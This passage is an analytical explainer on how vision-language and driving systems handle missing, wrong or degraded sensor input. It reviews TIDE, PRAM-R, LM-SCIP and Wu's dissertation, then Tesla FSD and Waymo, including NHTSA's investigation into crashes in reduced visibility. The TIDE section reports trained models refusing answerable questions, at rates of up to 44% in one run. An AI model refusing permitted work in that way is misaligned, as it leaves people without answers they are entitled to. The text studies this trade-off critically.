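*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, which shares several authors with Miah and colleagues' paper, traces the problem to the training objective. Ordinary training penalises a model by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct answer. The paper compares the best possible model that uses the picture with the best possible one that ignores it. The gap between their average penalties is

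I(A; V | Q)

The mutual information between the answer A and the picture V, given the question Q, measures how much the picture adds to what the question already reveals about the answer.

Suppose that "Yes" is the right answer to "Is there a car ahead?" in 90% of the training pictures. A model that reads the pictures perfectly has a penalty of 0. One that ignores them does best by always giving "Yes" a probability of 0.9, and its average penalty is

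−0.9 × ln 0.9 − 0.1 × ln 0.1 = 0.33

If "Yes" is right 99% of the time, the penalty for ignoring the pictures falls to 0.06, so training only slightly favors a model that uses them. The language model also starts out well trained on text, so it can easily answer from the wording before its connection to the pictures has been trained much.

If the picture adds any information, a model that ignores it has a higher penalty than one that uses it, so perfect training on unlimited data would favour the model that uses it. The claim that ordinary training can't rule out a model that ignores pictures is therefore slightly too strong. The calculation does show that the pressure to use pictures can be weak, though its strength depends on the questions. Across the ten sets used in the paper, pictures raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points.

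A second part of the argument is more convincing, and it applies even to a model that uses every picture it gets. Ordinary training data contain no questions with a missing or wrong picture, so the penalty does not determine how the model should answer such questions. The paper assumes that the model then behaves as if it had averaged over the pictures that usually go with the question. In the example, nine out of ten such pictures show a car, so the model answers "Yes" with a probability of 0.9. This assumption about how models generalise would explain why mirages tend to be typical scenes, but it does not follow from the mathematics.

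### Training a model to decline

The proposed remedy, TIDE, has two stages. In the first, only the projector learns. For each question, the software computes similarity scores between the question and five pictures, of which only picture 0 is right, and minimises

loss = −ln [exp(s₀ / 0.2) / (exp(s₀ / 0.2) + … + exp(s₄ / 0.2))]

If the model represents all five pictures alike, the loss is ln 5, or about 1.61. If the right picture scores 0.6 and the others score 0.2 each, the loss falls to 0.43. The projector therefore has to preserve the differences between pictures that matter for the question.

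In the second stage, the language model is trained with LoRA to give the normal answer when it receives the right picture and to refuse otherwise. Each of 3,000 questions appears four times, with the right picture, a black one, a wrong one of the same kind, and a wrong one of a different kind.

The team trained ten models this way, some with several random seeds, for a total of 15 runs. The share of invalid inputs that led to a mirage fell in every run, to between 3 and 18%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four runs, it fell from 74% to 0.4% with black pictures and from 24% to 3.5% with pictures of a different kind. With wrong pictures of the same kind, it fell only from 38% to 24%. A language model judged the answers, and a comparison with human labels suggests that it counted too many as mirages, both before and after training.

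A drawback is that the model also refuses questions it could have answered. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, these unnecessary refusals rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8%, ranging from 3.5% to 25% depending on the seed. In one run with InternVL3-8B, they reached 44%, and accuracy fell from 53% to 36%. Developers can reduce unnecessary refusals after training by making the first word of a refusal less probable, but this can increase mirages. In one Qwen run, it cut unnecessary refusals from 29% to 10%, while mirages rose from about 6% to 10%.

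The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on only some of the four kinds of example, without the first stage. The middle columns give mirage rates.

| Training examples | Black picture | Wrong picture, same kind | Wrong picture, different kind | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72% | 37% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Right pictures only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
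| Right and black pictures | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Right and wrong pictures | 22% | 15% | 2% | 26% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on correct pictures made the model much worse, which fits the argument about the training data. Training a model on black frames to prepare it for camera failure can still leave it prone to accepting wrong pictures. The model in the third row refused every black picture but accepted nearly every wrong one.

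Blurring valid pictures raised the refusal rate from 22% to 75% in the version trained on all four kinds of example. Some of these refusals are surely right, because the blur removed the detail needed to answer the question. But a driving model that stops answering whenever the lens is dirty would be little use unless something else takes over.

Training is not clearly better than a separate check at catching invalid inputs. A SigLIP gate in front of the original Qwen model reduced mirages to 6%, the same rate as in one TIDE run, and refused slightly fewer valid pictures. The TIDE-trained model answered 45% of the valid questions correctly and the gated model 38%, compared with 55% for the original model without a gate. On most of the other models, TIDE let through fewer mirages than the gate at the same refusal rate. On a separate benchmark, MMStar, TIDE reduced mirages from 38% to 5% without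 any loss of accuracy.

### A language model that chooses the sensors

Unlike a chatbot, which can refuse and wait for a better picture, a moving vehicle has to carry on with the sensors it has left. In *PRAM-R*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to choose which sensors the vehicle relies on. *VLC Fusion* similarly uses a vision-language model to adjust the weight of each sensor for conditions such as darkness, rain and camera blur.

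PRAM-R first computes simple diagnostics for each sensor. For the camera, these are brightness, contrast and the number of edges. For LiDAR, they include the density of points and the share of points that look like noise. For radar, they include the number of detected targets and the stability of their reflections. Qwen3-VL-8B receives these diagnostics with information about the weather, the light and the map. For each sensor, it returns a reliability score from 0 to 1 and a yes or no for whether the scene's complexity requires that sensor.

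The system keeps the sensors that pass both tests, meaning that the scene requires them and their reliability r is above a threshold. It then divides the weight among them in proportion to their scores:

weight of sensor i = rᵢ / sum of r over the selected sensors

Suppose that at night the camera has a reliability score of 0.3, LiDAR 0.9 and radar 0.6, and the threshold is 0.5. If the scene requires all three sensors, the system drops the camera and gives LiDAR a weight of 0.6 and radar 0.4. But if the language model classifies the scene as simple enough for camera and radar, only radar is both selected and above the threshold, so the system doesn't use LiDAR, its most reliable sensor. If no selected sensor is above the threshold, the system uses every sensor that is. The published rule doesn't cover the case where all the sensors are below the threshold.

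To prevent constant switching, the system turns a sensor back on only when its score rises clearly above the threshold, and turns it off only when the score falls clearly below it. In a test with artificially fluctuating scores, this cut the number of switches from 47 to 6. The system also averages the weights over time, so it reacts slowly when a sensor fails suddenly. With one update per second and a time constant of two seconds, a camera with a weight of 0.5 would still have a weight of 0.30 one second after its score fell to zero, and 0.18 after two seconds.

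Qwen3-VL is too slow to run before every driving decision, so PRAM-R has two loops. The fast loop processes the sensor data and controls the vehicle using the latest choice of sensors. The slow loop updates that choice and stores it in a memory so the system can reuse it in similar situations. In the experiments, the fast loop ran twice per second and the slow loop once per second.

On ten scenes from nuScenes, PRAM-R switched off 6.2% of the sensor inputs on average, usually LiDAR. With three sensors, this is equivalent to going without one of them about 19% of the time. Compared with using all the sensors, the average error of the predicted path rose 11%, from 1.01 to 1.12 metres, and the error at its end rose 8%, from 2.03 to 2.18 metres. Zhang and colleagues call the results comparable despite these increases, but ten scenes are too few to tell whether the difference is real.

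There may be no net savings, because an eight-billion-parameter model has to run every second to skip some LiDAR processing. The team did not measure the total computation or the delay, or compare the model with fixed rules, such as ignoring the camera below a certain brightness. Such rules would take almost no computation, and the language model bases its choice largely on the same few numbers, so it is hard to say what the model adds.

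### Radar from another roadside unit

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Empowered Multimodal Fusion Framework for Autonomous Driving*, weight a sensor by the quality of the connection that delivers its data. Their system, LM-SCIP, runs in a roadside unit with a camera. A building hides part of the junction from the unit's own radar, so the unit receives radar signals by radio from a second unit or a vehicle on the other side. The radio link can add noise even when the radar works perfectly.

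The receiver already measures the signal-to-noise ratio of the link. LM-SCIP turns this figure and the type of radio modulation into a few extra tokens and computes a gate g from them, a list of numbers between 0 and 1. It then rescales the combined camera and radar features:

output = normalised (features × (1 + g))

Since 1 + g lies between 1 and 2, the gate can weight one feature up to twice as much as another but can't switch any feature off. The extra tokens also go to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which processes the features further and may itself learn to discount the radar.

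On VIRAT, a collection of surveillance videos, the team measured the distance between the estimated and true positions of a person or vehicle.

| Version | Clear link (25 dB) | Noisy link (5 dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 0.371 m | 0.371 m |
| Camera and radar, link quality ignored | 0.235 m | 0.274 m |
| Camera and radar, weighted by link quality | 0.214 m | 0.244 m |

Weighting by link quality reduced the error by 3 centimetres on the noisy link and 2 centimetres on the clear one, so only about a third of the benefit is specific to a poor connection. With the poor link, the system's error was 0.244 metres, compared with the camera's 0.371 metres, so it must still be getting a lot of information from the radar. This doesn't fit Wang and colleagues' description of the system as falling back on the camera when the link is poor.

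VIRAT contains no radar data, so the team calculated the radar signals from each target's known distance, direction and speed and then added noise. These signals contain the correct position almost by construction, which makes the large advantage over the camera alone unsurprising.

### Spending computation on the better sensor

A vehicle's computer may not have time to process every sensor's data fully. *Adapting Multimodal Systems to Inference Time Variations* (Wu, 2026), a UCLA dissertation, describes a system without a language model that divides the available computation according to the quality of each input. During training, the encoders randomly skip some of their layers so that they learn to work with fewer. A small controller then selects which layers of each encoder to run, based on the inputs.

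Wu's first system, ADMN, located a toy car using a colour camera and a depth camera, whose encoders had 24 layers in total. In a test that simulated poor light for one camera or the other, the average error was 19 centimetres with all 24 layers. With only eight layers, the error was 67 centimetres when each camera got four, and 24 centimetres when ADMN's controller divided the layers between the cameras.

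The second system, SWAN, uses a 20-layer network to detect objects with a camera and LiDAR. It can skip layers it doesn't need and discard unimportant parts of the input. With artificially blurred camera images and a limit of four layers, its average precision was 55.9, compared with 45.0 for an equal split of the layers and 61.3 for the full network. The controller takes about 1.5 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, so it can run on every frame.

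A sensor with lower-quality data can still be the more useful one. When the LiDAR data were blurred and the camera images were clean, the controller still gave most of the layers to LiDAR, and an equal split did worse. PRAM-R's reliability scores may not reflect this, because they measure a sensor's condition rather than its contribution to the task.

Wu also tested SWAN on real rain and night recordings from nuScenes. The table gives average precision at night.

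| Layers allowed | Equal split | SWAN, trained on artificial faults | SWAN, also trained on real rain and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40.1 | 31.5 | 34.2 |
| 8 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 31.3 |
| 6 | 28.4 | 31.6 | 31.2 |
| 4 | 25.3 | 30.2 | 29.8 |

SWAN helps only when computation is very scarce. With 16 layers allowed, it did worse than the equal split, mainly because training on heavily damaged artificial data had led it to skip too many layers. Further training on real recordings recovered nearly all of this loss in rain but less than a third of it at night.

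### Tests without a broken sensor

None of these systems has been tested on a real sensor failure. Wu's night and rain recordings come closest, but the cameras and LiDAR in them worked normally. As the dissertation points out, driving datasets rarely contain severe sensor faults because the people who record them want good data. The sudden sensor failures in PRAM-R's tests were synthetic, and the team measured how often the system switched sensors, not how well it drove afterwards.

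A frozen camera's last frame has normal brightness, contrast and edges, so PRAM-R's diagnostics could give it a high reliability score. Yet in the robot tests, a frozen picture caused far more unwanted contact than a black one. Comparing successive frames would reveal the fault while the vehicle is moving, but a stationary vehicle on an empty street also records almost identical frames. The system could also compare one sensor's data with another's, much as MINT compares a predicted wrist view with the real one. If LiDAR shows a car approaching and the camera shows an unchanged road, at least one of them is wrong.

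Engineers could set up a realistic test without much difficulty by driving a car on a closed track and unplugging a camera, freezing its output or smearing its lens at random moments. They would need to record how far the car travels before the system stops relying on that camera, and how often the system rejects a working camera during ordinary driving.

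## Self-driving cars on the road at night and in glare

Cars on public roads meet low sun, fog and unlit streets every day, so they test sensors in real conditions that laboratory tests lack, but without laboratory controls. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, uses only cameras and requires a driver who is ready to take over. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, also rely on cameras. Waymo's driverless robotaxis combine cameras, LiDAR and radar.

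### Where the language models are

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with two parts that process sensor data. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, LiDAR and radar data over time and outputs objects and features for quick reactions. A vision-language model (VLM), trained with Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on driving, uses camera data to interpret rare situations. For instance, if a vehicle is burning by the roadside, the VLM can signal that the car should turn around even if the lane is physically clear. A third network takes the output of both parts, predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. The full models are too big for a vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them.

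The VLM has no direct control over the car. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes its output as "hints", because VLMs are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-CEO, Dmitri Dolgov, gives the example of an object appearing from behind a parked car. Milliseconds matter in that situation, and the fusion encoder handles it.

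Waymo mentions only camera data as the VLM's sensor input. If the VLM gets no other sensor data, darkness should weaken it more than the rest of the system. LiDAR would still show a person standing in the road, but the VLM would need the cameras to recognise a police officer waving traffic to the left. Waymo's earlier research model, EMMA, used no LiDAR or radar, which the company listed as a limitation in *Introducing EMMA* (2024).

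Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's evidence for approval in Europe, describes FSD as a neural network that learns from human driving and receives video from eight cameras. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, calls the design "end-to-end" and contrasts it with systems that separate perception from planning. There is no public evidence that a language model drives the car.

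Tesla uses what it calls a "reasoning model" to choose where to stop at the destination, such as a driveway or a car park, according to a copy of its release notes, Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9*. Tesla doesn't specify there what kind of model it is or which sensors it uses. The notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6* list extending reasoning to all driving behaviour as a future improvement. According to a talk summary posted by Merritt, which is weaker evidence, engineers can ask Tesla's network in ordinary language why it made a decision, but the answers don't drive the car.

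| | Tesla FSD (Supervised) | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors watching the road | Eight cameras | Cameras, LiDAR and radar |
| Language model | None known in the driving network | VLM trained with Gemini |
| Sensors the language model reads | – | Cameras |
| Response to a degraded camera | Warning to the driver, closer monitoring of attention | Not explained in its posts about its AI |
| Backup for a bad plan | Driver | Separate software that checks every path |

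The laboratory results for VLMs therefore apply at most to the slower part of Waymo's system. But any neural network can learn to depend on one input, and it can be difficult to detect that an input has failed.

### What happens when a camera degrades

When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when visibility was too poor for the cameras. Its 2026 release notes list a new warning about residue on the inside of the windscreen, and the car can now monitor the driver's attention more strictly when camera visibility is poor. In April 2026, Tesla upgraded the encoder that processes the camera images, partly to improve how it handles low-visibility scenes, according to Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9.8* (2026). The notes give no measurements.

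Waymo's posts explain what each sensor contributes but not what the car does when one fails. Radar can detect objects through heavy rain, fog and dust. Detailed maps help in poor visibility by showing where the kerb should be, but they don't show where pedestrians are. Waymo also has separate software that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. This guards against bad plans, but if every sensor missed a stopped car, the software would presumably not reject a path through it.

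### Nine crashes in poor visibility

On October 17, 2024, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. The investigation covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. On March 18, 2026, NHTSA moved the case to the next stage, an engineering analysis (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). By then it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. The analysis covers more vehicles, an estimated 3,203,754, largely because it includes newer model years. NHTSA is also examining six more recent crashes that may be related.

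FSD allegedly fails to detect when its cameras are impaired and to warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. At 105 kilometres per hour, a car travels 29 metres in a second, so a last-moment warning is of little use to a driver relying on the system.

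NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July 2 letter to Tesla, defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, such as glare, fog and airborne dust. It notes that headlights may clear ordinary darkness, so darkness alone is outside the investigation. The findings are therefore strong evidence about low sun but provide little evidence about dark streets.

Nine crashes are also very few for a system that Tesla's customers have used for billions of miles. NHTSA can't calculate a crash rate for glare without knowing how many of those miles were in glare. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying all the relevant crashes, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. The evidence shows that the warning system failed in several crashes where it should have helped, but not whether FSD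 crashes more often in glare than a human driver would.

### Tesla's updates

The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is concerned that even the updated software fails to detect glare and dust or to warn drivers properly. In March 2026, the agency still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

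Tesla announced "direct photon-counting" on an earnings call in April 2025 and said it eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras. The name suggests that the network reads the sensor's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture. This could preserve detail that processing discards, but it can't recover detail from a pixel that has reached its maximum value or from behind a layer of dust. NHTSA has asked for a technical description and test results.

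In its July letter, NHTSA also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. Tesla may have done this because drivers were getting too many false alarms, a problem the experimental detectors also had. But a driver who is watching the road, as Tesla requires, can easily miss a silent yellow message on a screen. NHTSA asked for the number of correct and false alarms, which would help show whether the change was reasonable. It also asked Tesla to justify 15 public statements, including Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

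Tesla had until August 12 to reply, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the 24 questions, including those about photon-counting, the individual crashes and driver alerts. NHTSA does not appear to have closed the case or announced a recall since then. The public may not learn much from Tesla's replies, because the company can ask for confidentiality. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that an earlier reply has no public version.

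### Grey kittens in Austin

The investigation covers supervised driving, not Tesla's robotaxis. But the release notes for version 2026.27.6 describe a single model for FSD and the robotaxis, so a weakness in one may well exist in the other. The consequences would differ, because a warning only helps if there is a driver to respond. The Cybercab, which Tesla put into commercial service in Austin on September 3, has no steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). It has to slow down or stop by itself when its cameras fail.

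At the beginning of October 2026, Elon Musk announced that Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin would run until 11 pm instead of 10 pm. Musk wrote that the main problem was to avoid running over pets that are hard to see at night, "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". *Elon Musk Admits Why Tesla Robotaxis Can't Be Trusted at Night* (Tangermann, 2026) repeats the news site Electrek's objection that the sun was setting in Austin soon after 7 pm, so it was no darker at 11 than at 10. The extra hour therefore isn't evidence that the cars had become better at seeing in the dark, and darkness alone can't explain why the service had stopped at 10.

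Still, the remark is an unusually direct admission that low contrast at night is a problem for the cameras. LiDAR and radar don't need a contrast in colour, but Tangermann's claim that they would "certainly" pick up a kitten of any colour is too strong. A kitten is small and close to the ground, so only a few laser pulses may hit it at a distance, and the software still has to distinguish it from a plastic bag. A Waymo car killed a cat in 2025 despite having cameras, LiDAR and radar.

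### Whether extra sensors help or conflict

After more than 200 million driverless miles, Waymo considers the data "clear" that safe operation on a large scale needs more than cameras. The sensors also cover one another's weaknesses, and radar adds the ability to measure speed. According to TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can't support fully autonomous driving systems*, Dolgov accepts that people can drive with their eyes alone, but argues that a camera-only system could only "approximately match" a human driver, and Waymo wants to do considerably better.

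Waymo gained its experience in cars with all three kinds of sensor, which weakens the argument from experience. Those miles show that the combination works, but they don't show that a car without LiDAR would have crashed. Waymo may well have internal examples of pedestrians that only the LiDAR detected, but its post doesn't include any.

Tesla also argues that humans drive with two eyes, while its cars have eight cameras covering every direction. Musk adds that LiDAR and radar "reduce safety due to sensor contention". If the radar gets a strong echo from a metal bridge while the cameras show a clear road, a car that relies on the radar brakes unnecessarily, but one that relies on the cameras may miss a real obstacle on another occasion. The concern is legitimate, since adding LiDAR made two driving models perform worse in the laboratory. However, a better connection fixed the problem in one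 of them, so sensor conflict seems to be at least partly a design problem.

Disagreement between sensors can also be useful. If glare had hidden the car ahead from the cameras while a radar still detected it, the mismatch could have triggered a warning. A car with only cameras can compare overlapping views, but low sun is likely to affect all the cameras that face it. This seems to be the strongest argument against Tesla's choice to rely on cameras, and it fits what NHTSA found. The agency has also asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of cameras. The document's contents are not public, so its title is only weak evidence of what Tesla knew.

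### Why crash figures can't settle the argument

Waymo reports 82 to 92% fewer crashes, depending on severity, than an average human driver in its cities, over more than 170 million miles. Tesla reports 40 to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road, with Full Self-Driving (FSD) than when people drive Teslas themselves with active safety features on.

These percentages have different baselines, and the cars are used differently. Waymo operates in selected cities with detailed maps and no driver. FSD drives well over half its miles on highways, and its human drivers prevent some crashes. Their software also differs. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo said that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety standard, so Waymo wouldn't attribute the whole difference to sensors either.

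Tesla acknowledges that its fleet comparison doesn't control for traffic, weather or light, and that drivers choose when to switch FSD on. Their choices can completely hide a weakness in FSD. In the following invented example, FSD is as safe as human drivers in clear conditions and twice as dangerous as they are in glare, but drivers usually switch it off when the sun is low.

| | Miles in glare | Crashes per million miles, clear | Crashes per million miles, glare | Crashes per million miles, overall |
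|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 1 | 2 | 1.10 |
| FSD | 2% | 1 | 4 | 1.06 |

FSD does slightly better overall, although it is never safer than people. Missing reports could further distort the real figures. Senator Markey's office points out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it to Tesla.

Tesla's tests on fixed routes in six European cities are closer to a controlled experiment because they separate results by weather and time of day. The company reports no safety-critical events in over 230,000 encounters with features such as traffic lights and roundabouts. But all the cars had the same cameras, so the tests can't show what LiDAR would have added.

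Waymo could measure how much LiDAR helps at night by replaying its recorded night drives in simulation with and without the LiDAR data. It would have to train a separate camera-only version for the comparison, because the existing model has probably learned to depend on LiDAR.
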